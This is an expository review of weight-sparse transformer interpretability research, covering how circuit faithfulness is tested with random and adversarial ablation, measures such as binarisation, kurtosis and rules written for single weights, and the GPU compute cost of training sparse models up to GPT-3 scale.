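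Random ablation may miss a harmful combination. If a failure appears only when 10 particular nodes are ablated and 10 others are not, ablating each node with probability one half finds it about once in a million tries (2²⁰). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) therefore also uses adversarial ablation. An optimiser adjusts the ablations of the supposedly unimportant components by gradient ascent to maximise the error, and training then changes the decomposition to reduce that error.

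They applied the method to a dense four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The original model had a loss of 2.71, which rose to 2.84 under random ablations. Adversarial ablations did much more damage. The table gives the divergence between the original and ablated models' predictions, which is 0 when they are identical:

| Steps of adversarial optimisation | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
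| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160, but add that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. The commenter on Drori's post explains that an unrestricted adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. Each ignored component may have a tiny effect on a given input, and the adversary can choose those whose effects add up in the wrong direction. To limit this, the commenter's group makes the adversary use the same ablations for a whole batch of inputs, so it can't tailor them to the noise in each one.

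Whether a circuit passes an adversarial test depends on how hard the adversary is allowed to try, and there is no agreed standard for that. No published study appears to have pruned a weight-sparse model with random or adversarial ablations, so it is not known how much larger its circuits would be.

### Errors, consistency and specificity

A high average score can hide differences on individual inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that a hand-built circuit with a faithfulness score of 0.956 reproduced only 15.2% of the full model's errors. An average of task performance doesn't penalize a circuit for being right where the model is wrong, even though such a circuit can't be doing the same thing as the model. The result depended on the task and the method. On a task about completing code documentation, an automatically found circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors.

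Agreement between a circuit and the model on a single input is even weaker evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can give the same output as the model on that input while computing a very different function. Gao and colleagues' circuits avoid the most extreme version of this problem because each circuit has to work for a whole task.

Gao and colleagues' comparison of sparse and dense models also depends less on an arbitrary choice of target, because the sparse model's circuits were smaller across the whole range of target losses. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), by contrast, the result depended on the target. A standard model and one trained to resist adversarial inputs needed circuits of about the same size to reach 85% faithfulness, but the standard model needed a much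 larger circuit to get close to 100%.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes another way to overstate a circuit's quality. Many studies select particular connections but then test the circuit while keeping all the selected components' outgoing connections, so the result can depend on connections that the explanation leaves out. Gao and colleagues count every nonzero weight between two nodes of the circuit, which avoids this but makes the circuits look larger.

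Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, add two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that different prompts for the same task use mostly the same nodes. It should also be specific, meaning that removing it hurts performance on its own task more than on others. They tested six tasks on five dense models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The circuits were made of either single neurons or whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

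Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent but not specific. With one method of finding circuits, a median of 88.6% of the components in a single prompt's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's other prompts. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The necessity test can't detect this lack of specificity, because the model fails without the circuit either way. Single-neuron circuits were specific, but their median overlap between prompts was only 3.9%.

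The set of components found depended more on the method than on the task. Two methods applied to the same task found sets of heads and blocks with an average overlap of 0.23 (the number of shared components divided by the total number of distinct components in both sets). One of the methods, applied to two different tasks, found sets with an overlap of 0.56.

Gao and colleagues use nodes as small as Li and Subramani's neurons, but apply one mask to all prompts, so each search produces a single circuit per task by design. Repeated searches can still disagree, as Drori's 77 circuits did. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" for cases where two circuits both preserve a model's performance but share few edges. An easy test of specificity would be to ablate the circuit for each of the 20 existing tasks and measure performance on every task, which would take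 400 measurements.

A high faithfulness score may also be a poor guide to whether a circuit is useful for anything else. *CircuitKIT* (2026) used ten methods to rank the parts of a 3-billion-parameter model by importance, then compressed the model by deleting the lowest-ranked 30%. Methods with higher faithfulness scores tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This result comes from one model and one task. Compression also has a different goal from explanation, because the model must keep working without the deleted parts.

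### Testing circuits in larger models

The sufficiency and necessity tests remain affordable as models grow, because each needs only one ablated version of the model, however large the circuit is. More thorough tests quickly become impossible. To prove that no smaller part of a circuit is enough, a researcher has to test every subset of its edges. To find edges that depend on one another, it takes a test for every pair:

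| Edges in the circuit | Pairs | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (string closing) | 36 | 512 |
| 500 | 124,750 | about 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 4,000 | about 8 million | about 10¹²⁰⁴ |

The last two rows correspond roughly to the smallest and largest average circuits on Gao and colleagues' frontier. Senthil Kumar ran the full subset test on 19 small circuits from models trained to concentrate a behaviour in few edges. Eleven were as small as possible, and the other eight contained removable edges. Testing pairs of edges also revealed dependencies that removing one edge at a time had missed.

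Causal scrubbing requires a claim about what each node means, so larger circuits take more human work. Adversarial ablation requires many extra passes through the model for each test, so using it at every step of a pruning search would multiply the compute needed.

The tests that take little compute may also become less informative in larger models. The number of ways to choose 30 nodes rises from about 10⁹⁸ in the two-layer example to about 10¹²⁵ in a model with 180,000 nodes, so the search has more chances to construct a behaviour that the model doesn't have. The necessity test could also weaken if larger models have more backup paths that take over when a circuit is removed.

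Nobody appears to have measured how faithfulness changes with the width or L0 of a weight-sparse model. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Gao and colleagues restricted each node in a circuit to two possible values, a strict version of the first causal scrubbing condition. Wider models with the same L0 generally performed better under this restriction, though the results were very noisy.

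This gap affects the main scaling result, that circuits shrank as the models got wider. A wider model has more nodes to search through, which may also make it easier to assemble a small circuit that the model doesn't use. If so, part of the improvement could be spurious. Running Drori's nonsense task at several widths would help to settle this. If the nonsense circuits shrank as fast as the real ones, smaller circuits would be weak evidence that wider models are easier to understand.

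## Do other measures of interpretability agree with circuit size?

Circuit size counts the connections a behaviour needs, but a small circuit can still contain nodes that nobody can explain. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability and think a better measure could come closer to what a person can understand. They also tried two other measures, binarisation and kurtosis. Like circuit size, both improve when a model gets wider. However, adding nonzero weights makes circuits larger but their nodes easier to binarise.

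### Binarisation

"This neuron is active inside strings" is a complete description of a neuron's activity only if the size of its activation doesn't matter. It is incomplete if, for example, the activation is 2 in some strings and 7 in others, and later parts of the model respond to the difference.

Binarisation tests for this by allowing each node in a circuit only two values. Gao and colleagues replace a node's activation x with

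ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise

where ℓ and r are two numbers fitted to that node. If ℓ is 1 and r is 7, for example, an activation of 2 becomes 1 and an activation of 5 becomes 7. If the circuit still performs its task, a researcher only has to explain when each node is high and when it is low.

To find starting values for ℓ and r, the researchers try cutoffs a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way from the node's lowest observed activation to its highest. For each cutoff, they set ℓ to the average of the activations below it and r to the average of those above it, and they keep the pair that reduces performance least. They introduce the step gradually, starting from a function that leaves activations unchanged.

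The circuits are pruned to a task loss of 0.15. Binarisation raises the average loss across tasks to between roughly 0.25 and 0.50, depending on the model. At those losses, the correct token has a probability of about 78% and 61% respectively, compared with 50% from guessing between the two possible tokens. Even the best models therefore lose some accuracy, and the worst lose most of their advantage over guessing.

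The results are noisy, but models with more total parameters are generally easier to binarise when the number of nonzero weights (L0) is held fixed. With the total held fixed, models with more nonzero weights are also generally easier to binarise, although their circuits are larger.

Gao and colleagues don't explain the second trend. One possibility is that a model with few connections has to put more information into each activation. For example, a single node can represent four nesting depths with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Two on/off nodes can also represent them, but they need more connections. The single node would score better on circuit size but worse on binarisation.

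Alternatively, larger circuits may be easier to binarise because the test has more numbers to fit. Each node has its own ℓ and r, so a circuit of 200 nodes has 400 of them and a circuit of 20 nodes has 40. This explanation can't easily account for why wider models are also easier to binarise, since their circuits have fewer edges.

### Readable nodes that fail the test

Some nodes have an obvious meaning but can't be reduced to two values. One node in the bracket-counting circuit has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. Any cutoff puts two of these in the same group, so the node counts as a failure under binarisation even though a person can understand it easily.

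Other nodes change gradually. Gao and colleagues found attention key channels whose values grow throughout the text, so that a head pays more attention to recent tokens. Suppose a key rises from 1 at the first token to 100 at the hundredth. If it were limited to two values, the first 50 tokens might all get 25.5 and the last 50 might all get 75.5. The head could still favour the second half of the text, but it could not tell the latest token from one 40 tokens earlier. Yet the original channel has a short explanation, that it measures how far into the text the token is.

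A circuit can therefore be readable and still fail the binarisation test. The researchers binarise circuits after pruning them, so any unfaithfulness in the pruned circuit carries over to the binarised one.

### Kurtosis

Activations are easier to interpret when most are close to zero and only a few are large, because each token then involves only a few nodes. The obvious way to measure this is to count the activations that aren't zero. That doesn't work for the residual stream, where values are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues use kurtosis instead. For a set of values x with average μ, it is

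average of (x − μ)⁴ / (average of (x − μ)²)²

The fourth power gives extreme values much more influence than the square does, so kurtosis is high when a few values are far from the average and the rest are close to it. Suppose that some channels hold 1 and the others hold 0:

| Share of channels that hold 1 | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 8.1 |
| 1% | 98 |

Multiplying all the values by ten would leave these numbers unchanged, so researchers can compare models whose activations differ in scale.

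The kurtosis of the final residual stream rises as L0 falls and as the total parameter count grows. The logarithm of the average kurtosis ranges from about 2.25 to about 4.25 across the models. If it is a natural logarithm, the average kurtosis ranges from about 10 to about 70. In the simplified example, the share of channels holding 1 would fall from about 8% to about 1.4%.

Kurtosis thus agrees with circuit size about L0 and width. But it is an indirect measure, since it depends only on how a channel's values are distributed, not on what they mean. A channel with large values on a few tokens inside strings and a few unrelated tokens in loops could have the same kurtosis as one that responds only to strings. Higher kurtosis isn't always better either, because forcing activations to be very sparse made the loss and the circuits worse.

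Gao and colleagues base the link between sparse activations and readable nodes mainly on experience. They also chose residual channels at random, excluding dead ones, and compared texts on which each channel's activation was near the top or bottom of its range. They describe these channels as somewhat interpretable. They add that such small models are unlikely to represent very complex concepts, so this may be an easy case.

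### Writing a rule for a single weight

In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim published a test that takes one nonzero weight in the full model and checks whether a short rule can predict where in ordinary text that weight matters. The test needs neither a task nor a pruned circuit.

They first set the weight to zero and run the model on a body of text. At each position, they compare the new next-token predictions with the original ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predictions are identical. They then select positions in order of decreasing divergence until these account for 90% of the total.

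A language model, Gemini 3 Flash in the main experiments, reads the selected positions with up to eight tokens of context on either side. It writes a short Python function that returns true where the weight should matter and false elsewhere. For example, the function for one weight in layer 6 of the model from Gao and colleagues returns true if the current token is `import` or `from`. The language model writes 100 candidate functions for each weight, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one.

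To compute the score, they measure the model's loss on the text in four conditions. The following numbers are an invented example, with a larger effect than single weights usually have:

| Condition | Symbol | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight intact everywhere | CE_intact | 1.200 |
| Weight zeroed everywhere | CE_ablated | 1.210 |
| Weight restored only where the rule holds | CE_rule | 1.201 |
| Weight restored only where the rule doesn't hold | CE_elsewhere | 1.209 |

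Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is restored where the rule holds:

recovery = 1 − (CE_rule − CE_intact) / (CE_ablated − CE_intact)

= 1 − 0.001/0.010 = 0.9

Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight is restored everywhere else:

inverse = 1 − (CE_elsewhere − CE_intact) / (CE_ablated − CE_intact)

= 1 − 0.009/0.010 = 0.1

A good rule has a high recovery and a low inverse, so the score takes the worse of the two:

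score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse) = min(0.9, 0.9) = 0.9

A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75. The rule must also hold at no more than half of the positions in the text, because otherwise a rule that is always true would get a perfect score while explaining nothing. A rule that picks 40% of positions at random recovers about 40% of the damage and scores about 0.4, so with this limit a random rule should score at most about 0.5.

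The cap is the main check on broad rules. In most of the examples that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim print, recovery and inverse add up to about 1, so the inverse adds little information. If a weight matters only at digits, the rule "the token is a digit or a punctuation mark" would still recover all the damage, and it would pass as long as those tokens made up no more than half the text. A passing rule therefore covers the places where the weight matters, but it may also cover many others.

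### How many weights have a rule that works

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested four models. One is a weight-sparse model from Gao and colleagues. Two, one sparse and one dense, share an architecture and come from the replication in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The fourth is Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on a broad collection of text.

If a language model writes 100 rules, one may fit the sample by chance. The researchers therefore split the text into 12 slices, use only the first to write and choose the rule, and test it on slices the language model never saw. For the strictest result, the robust rate, they use ten new slices. The weight's average score must reach 0.75 and be clearly above what an uninterpretable weight would get, given how much the scores vary between slices.

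| Model | Same text | One new slice | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Replication, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights sampled from each model's MLP blocks. The comparison within the replication is the most informative, because the two models share an architecture and training data. On one new slice, the sparse model's rate is about twice the dense model's. The sparse model's robust rate is about six times the dense model's.

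The gap widens because the scores of many of the dense models' rules depended on the particular text sampled. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim estimated that if they drew new text, about 85 to 90% of the variation between weights' scores would remain for the sparse models, but only 47% for Pythia-70m.

The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31%. This range doesn't match any column of the results, and the paper doesn't explain how it was calculated. The abstract of the workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which match the results on one new slice. The robust rates are safer to quote because they depend least on the choice of text.

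Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation. This is true mainly because they count zero weights as trivially interpretable. At a density of 1%, zeros make up 99% of weights, and a robust rate of 15% among the nonzero weights adds only 0.15 percentage points.

### What the rules reveal about neurons

Most of the rules check whether the current token is in a short list. Some also check a neighbouring token, for example, whether the previous word ends in "-ed", but few use tokens more than two or three positions away.

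Even such simple rules can show that a neuron does more than its activations suggest. One neuron in the replication's sparse model is most active on verbs of speech, such as "announced" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero incoming weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied the 20 with the strongest effects:

| What the weights respond to | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Verbs of speech, such as "said" and "shouted" | 6 |
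| Mainly verbs of thought, such as "believed" | 3 |
| "Would" and "could" | 1 |
| Commas and full stops between clauses | 7 |
| Narrower cases, such as the word "as" | 3 |

The weights for verbs of speech raise the neuron's activation, while those for verbs of thought lower it and keep the neuron from responding to words like "thought". Someone who looked only at the neuron's most active examples would miss the connections that lower its activation.

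Not all 20 rules pass. The rule for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27. The other 66 incoming weights had effects too small to measure on the sample, so the description of the neuron leaves out more than three-quarters of its connections.

One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. The rules for these weights separate numbers by length, with some for single digits and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. The neuron's activation combines these signals.

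### What the test can't detect

The sparse model's 15% rate, like the other models' rates, depends heavily on which language model writes the rules. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The share of interpretable weights differed by up to about 30 percentage points and was higher when a stronger model wrote the rules. The four tested models ranked in the same order each time.

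The rates also depend on what a rule can express. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark while the string is still open. Whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string depends on the tokens before it. The best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, but allowing rules to use tokens up to eight positions back raised the score to 0.83. Other weights might need rules about syntax or whether a phrase refers to a person. The researchers therefore describe their rates as a lower bound on what the method could find.

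Another difficulty is that most single weights have little effect. In all four models, the change in loss ranges from above 0.001 to below 0.000001, and the smallest changes are hard to distinguish from numerical noise. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that change the loss by at least 0.0001 are robustly interpretable. The dense models have very few weights with such large effects, so they could look less interpretable because the signal is weaker. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models are still more interpretable when they compare weights with effects of similar size, so the weaker signal is less likely to be the whole explanation.

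Zeroing a useful weight may also change almost nothing if another weight is redundant with it. The bracket-counting model repeats computations, which suggests that this could happen in sparse models too.

The choice of text may have affected the results for the code model. Its training data isn't public, so the researchers used CodeParrot, another collection of Python code. The model does better on this code than on unrelated text, with a loss of 2.34, compared with 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia. But the models on the frontier plot from Gao and colleagues have losses of about 0.9 to 1.3 on their own data, so CodeParrot probably differs noticeably from the code model's training data.

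The rates cover only weights in MLP blocks, though Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do show one attention weight with a readable rule. The lack of a rate for attention weights matters for circuits such as string closing, where attention carries the answer from one position to another.

Finally, a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it does. The same rule could fit two weights that both matter at opening quotation marks, even if one raises a neuron's activation and the other lowers it. Even with a perfect set of rules, explaining a computation would therefore also require the weights' values and connections.

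### Where the measures agree

| Measure | What it tests | What it misses | More nonzero weights, same total | More width, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit size | How few edges are enough for a task | Whether the nodes have a clear meaning | Worse | Better |
| Binarisation | Whether two values per node are enough | Readable nodes with several levels | Better | Better, with noisy results |
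| Kurtosis | Whether a few activations are much larger than the rest | What the large activations mean | Worse | Better |
| Rules for single weights | Whether a short rule predicts when a weight matters | What the weight does | Unknown | Unknown |

Wider models do better on all three measures with scaling data. The kurtosis result makes the benefit of width more convincing, because errors in the pruning search can't affect it. Binarisation does depend on that search, so its agreement with circuit size is weaker evidence.

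The disagreement over L0 makes circuit size harder to interpret. Suppose a model gets more nonzero weights, and its average circuit grows from 500 edges to 1,000 while the nodes go from having many meaningful levels to having two. A person might need about as much explanation as before to understand the circuit. The published results don't include a measure that combines the number of connections with the difficulty of explaining each node, so they can't show which effect is larger.

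The study of single weights could help with this, but so far it covers only two sparse models. The sparser one (about 1% density, versus 2%) has the higher robust rate, but it also has a different architecture and was trained on code instead of stories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of density. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim propose applying the test to larger sparse models, and using the robust rate to compare architectures or even as a training target. Gao and colleagues' released models would allow a first comparison across L0 and width without new training, as long as the same language model wrote all the rules.

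## What does it cost to train larger sparse models?

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as a dense model of comparable capability. In their preprint, they don't explain how they derived this range or divide it among causes, but a rough count of the arithmetic shows where much of the extra compute could come from.

### Where the compute goes

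Training a dense transformer takes about

6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in three matrix products, and each product costs one multiplication and one addition per weight. The first product computes a layer's output, and the other two compute gradients.

Weight-sparse training currently takes about as much compute as dense training with the same total parameter count, because the GPU still multiplies by the zeros. The largest models on the frontier plot have 1.9 billion weights in total. If 14.8 million of them are nonzero, about one operation in 128 involves a nonzero weight, and if 0.9 million are, about one in 2,100 does.

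The larger total parameter count therefore adds compute only because the hardware does arithmetic on the zeros. If the hardware could skip them, a very wide model would take little compute to train. If a dense model with 10 million weights reached the same loss as one of these 1.9-billion-weight models on the same text, the sparse model would have needed 190 times as many operations, which is within the estimated range.

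Dead neurons waste compute because the GPU still does the arithmetic for them, though they contribute nothing to capability. Gao and colleagues report that their training leaves many neurons dead but don't say how many. Selecting the largest weights and activations also takes a significant share of the running time.

The long dense phase at the start of training currently takes no extra time, because a step takes the same time at any density. It would add time only if software could skip zeros, making sparse steps faster.

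### Why scattered zeros don't speed up a GPU

Most of a modern GPU's speed comes from its tensor cores, which multiply blocks of numbers called tiles. The GPU copies whole tiles, whose entries are stored next to each other, from main memory to a small, fast memory on the chip. The tensor cores then multiply the tiles, and the GPU writes the results back.

The GPU could skip a tile only if every weight in it were zero. A tile of 128 by 64 weights has 8,192 entries, so at a density of 0.1% it contains about eight nonzero weights on average. If the nonzero weights are scattered at random, the chance that a tile has none is about 0.03%. The GPU therefore has to load and multiply nearly every tile, even though almost all the weights are zero.

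CUDA cores, the GPU's general-purpose units, work on single numbers and can skip zeros, but they are much slower. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second on its tensor cores and about 60 trillion on everything else. If a dense multiplication takes F operations and a fraction d of the weights is nonzero, skipping zeros is faster when

d × F / 60 < F / 989

which means that d must be below about 6%. In this ideal case, the CUDA cores compare with the tensor cores as follows:

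| Density | Time on CUDA cores, skipping zeros (tensor cores = 1) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8.2 |
| 6% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | 0.016 |

In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the CUDA cores were faster only below a density of 1%. Sparse multiplication has to store the position of each nonzero weight, look it up and fetch scattered values from memory. The break-even density of 1%, instead of the ideal 6%, suggests that this overhead makes sparse multiplication about six times slower than the ideal. With the same overhead at a density of 0.1%, it would still be about ten times as fast as dense multiplication.

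*Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested replacing one matrix from a Llama-1B model with a sparse matrix at 5% density plus a compact low-rank part. The weights took up 54.5% less memory, but the multiplication took 37 times as long. The test used an older GPU and PyTorch's standard sparse format, so specialised code could be faster.

Gao and colleagues argue that even hardware designed for sparse models could not match the efficiency of dense hardware. Moving weights in tiles wastes memory bandwidth on zeros, while moving them individually requires extra wiring to send any weight to any arithmetic unit, which leaves less room for the units. This argument concerns how many operations a chip can do, but a sparse model also needs fewer of them. At a density of 0.1%, a chip that was 100 times less efficient per operation would still take a tenth as long as one that multiplied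 all the zeros.

### Partial fixes for current hardware

The tensor cores in recent Nvidia GPUs can skip zeros if the zeros follow a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. A very sparse matrix nearly always fits this pattern already. At 1% density with random positions, only about four groups in a million contain more than two nonzero weights. But the hardware skips only half of the entries, even if 99% of them are zero, so the multiplication can be at most twice as fast.

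Gao and colleagues tried 2:4 sparsity and got some improvement, especially at densities between 1% and 50%, but generally less than a factor of two. One difficulty is that the weights change at every training step, so the software has to repack them into the 2:4 format each time. It also needs two packed versions of each matrix, because the backward pass reads the matrix in transposed form. *Small LLMs* (2026) reports meaningful speedups from 2:4 sparsity on A100 and H100 GPUs, but none from zeros in arbitrary positions.

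The researchers had more success with selecting the largest values. PyTorch's standard method sorts the numbers, which is slow, so the researchers instead search for a threshold with the right number of values above it. To keep 1,000 weights out of a million, for example, the program might find 400 weights above 0.5 and 3,000 above 0.25, and then try 0.375. Each trial reads and counts the values but writes very little to memory. This method helped most with activations, because the GPU can search many short lists at once.

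An approximate threshold might be faster still. Training doesn't seem especially sensitive to small selection errors, as long as the last few steps are exact. But one approximate method made training worse because it divided the weights into groups that lined up with the rows of the matrix, which imposed an unintended pattern on the connections.

### Why training is harder to speed up than inference

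When a model is only in use, its weights stay fixed, so software can convert them to a sparse format once. During training, the weights keep changing, and one of the three matrix products contains no sparse matrix at all:

| Product | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Layer output | Sparse weights and dense activations |
| Error signal for the previous layer | Sparse weights and dense error signals |
| Gradient of the weights | Dense activations and dense error signals |

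In a dense model, each product takes about the same number of operations as the others. Even if sparse software cut the time for the first two to zero, a training step would still take a third as long as before.

Training soon discards most of the weight gradient, but all of it must first be computed to choose which zeroed weights to restore. Gao and colleagues think they could save memory by selecting the largest entries during the multiplication, so the GPU never stores the full gradient. Avoiding the computation is harder, but they suggest approximating the selection or spreading it over many steps, much as *Rigging the Lottery* does. If the full gradient were computed only once every 100 steps, the computation spent looking for new connections would fall to about 1% of its current level.

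The optimiser also stores two running averages for each weight, including the zeros. At four bytes per value, the weights, gradients and both averages of a 1.9-billion-weight model take about 30 gigabytes. Storing the same four values for each of 14.8 million nonzero weights would take about 0.24 gigabytes, plus space for their positions.

Gao and colleagues tried keeping the averages only for the most important entries, using several measures of importance and several multiples of L0. This always made training noticeably worse at reasonable sizes. They propose three alternatives:

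- accept the damage if the savings are large enough
- use a simpler optimiser, such as plain gradient descent or signSGD
- combine sparse averages with Adafactor, an optimiser that stores much less information per weight

SignSGD could be a poor fit because it moves every weight by the same amount, so all zeroed weights would have the same magnitude after a step. The large ε in AdamW avoids this problem.

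*Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) describes a newer method that stores gradients and running averages only for nonzero weights. At a density of 10%, the running averages take up about a tenth of the usual memory. A density of 10% is about 100 times that of the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues, so this result doesn't show whether the method would avoid the damage they found.

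The long dense phase would limit the speedup even if all of these problems were solved. The usual schedule anneals over the first half of training, so density averages about 25% over the whole run. Software that skipped every zero with no overhead would therefore make training at most four times faster. The largest and sparsest models anneal over 80% of training, which lowers the limit to 2.5 times.

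On an H100 the speedup would be smaller, because skipping zeros saves time only below 6% density. The usual schedule reaches 6% density 47% of the way through training, so the run would still take about half as long as before. Gao and colleagues also tested much faster schedules, which would avoid most of the training time above 6% density and reach a similar final loss.

The researchers think the software problems can be solved. Early in the project they tried changes to the optimiser that would have let them use sparse kernels, the low-level GPU programs that multiply sparse matrices. They stopped because many of the changes required redesigning their code in ways that would have slowed down other experiments.

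### Do newer kernels change the estimate?

Researchers have continued to develop faster sparse kernels, but mostly for other kinds of sparsity. In *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a kernel that they say is the first to run faster than dense multiplication on modern data-centre GPUs when half the weights are zero in arbitrary positions. The kernel moves most of the nonzero weights into the 2:4 pattern and processes the few remaining ones on the CUDA cores.

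This kernel is for generating text one token at a time in small batches, where the GPU spends most of its time loading weights. With large batches, as in training, arithmetic takes most of the time and the kernel is slower than dense multiplication. It is also no faster than an earlier kernel when the matrix is very sparse.

*cuTeSpMM* (2025) handles densities closer to those of weight-sparse models. It uses tensor cores to multiply matrices with well over 99% zeros, but it is designed mainly for graphs and scientific computing. No published study appears to have used it to train a weight-sparse language model.

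Zeros save more time when they follow a regular pattern. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) arranges the nonzero weights along diagonals. At 10% density, training was 1.59 times as fast as for a dense model, and inference was up to 3.1 times as fast. At 40% density, training was slightly slower than for a dense model. Restricting connections to diagonals would also limit which channels each neuron can take input from, and the effect on the model's circuits is unknown.

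Sparse activations are also easier to exploit than sparse weights. If a neuron is inactive, the GPU can skip all its outgoing weights, which can be stored next to each other. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models with billions of parameters in which more than 99% of MLP activations were zero. Their kernels made training up to 21.9% faster, which is useful for ordinary models but far smaller than a factor of 100.

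CPUs handle scattered zeros better than GPUs. With 99% of the weights initially zero, the method in *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (2026) took 49% less time to train a network with a sparse CPU package than with the standard PyTorch code. But the package doesn't run on GPUs.

None of this work gives a new figure for how many times more compute it takes to train a weight-sparse language model than an ordinary one. A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still describes weight-sparse training as needing substantially more compute.

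### Mixtures of experts

A weight-sparse mixture of experts could avoid some of the arithmetic on zeros. If a model has 64 experts and sends each token through two of them, the GPU can skip the other 62, so the expert layers use only 1/32 of the operations needed to run all 64. Each expert is a separate block of memory, which suits the tensor cores, but the zeros inside the two chosen experts would still take time to process.

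There is also some evidence that this design helps interpretability. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found that models using a smaller share of their experts were more monosemantic, but they did not make the weights inside the experts sparse. Gao and colleagues propose combining mixture of experts with weight sparsity, but nobody appears to have published a language model that does this, so the cost of training one is unknown.

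The most similar method with measured resource use has sparse activations and dense weights. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou et al., 2026) converts the residual stream into a sparse code before every MLP block. The code has many more possible entries than the stream has channels, and each entry has a fixed direction in the stream. Loading all these directions from memory would be slow, so the GPU computes each one from the entry's index. For each channel, it counts the ones among certain binary digits of the index, and the channel's value is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. A hierarchy similar to a mixture of experts lets the GPU score only some of the entries.

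| Model size | Extra training tokens for the same loss | Extra time per token | Total cost (dense = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million | 9.4 times | 1.47 times | about 14 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.7 times | 1.22 times | about 8 |

Mack and colleagues present this design as a middle ground between weight-sparse models and methods that interpret a finished dense model. It takes much less compute to train than a weight-sparse model, but it lacks the short lists of connections that make weight-sparse circuits readable. The sparse code also covers only the inputs to MLP blocks. In early experiments, using it before attention gave a similar loss but worse interpretability.

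### A sparse model as capable as GPT-3

Gao and colleagues propose training a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3. They don't expect to train interpretable frontier models, but researchers could study the series for patterns that also occur in frontier models. This would work only if sparse and dense models learn similar circuits. As preliminary evidence, Gao and colleagues found that the two kinds of model predict mostly the same tokens poorly. Their losses on individual tokens were about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models trained from different random starts. But models with similar losses can still compute their predictions differently.

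OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which took a published 3.14 × 10²³ operations. The table multiplies this by the estimated range and shows how long each run would take on 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak speed:

| Model | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2 hours |
| Sparse model at 100 times the cost | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 9 days |
| Sparse model at 1,000 times the cost | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3 months |

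Developers rarely publish how much compute they use to train their largest models. Outside estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest runs of 2025. Training a sparse model at GPT-3's level could therefore take slightly more compute than GPT-4 or nearly as much as the largest 2025 runs. A large AI company could afford either, but the larger run would compete with its main products for hardware.

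Scaling up would also take more than one training run, because Gao and colleagues propose a series of models and search for a new learning rate in every experiment. Finding circuits would take still more compute. Each circuit requires 256 pruning searches, and each search has to run the compute-intensive sparse model many times.

The cost could be lower than the table suggests, since developers can now train a dense model to GPT-3's level with much less compute than OpenAI used in 2020. It is unclear how much of that progress would carry over to sparse models.

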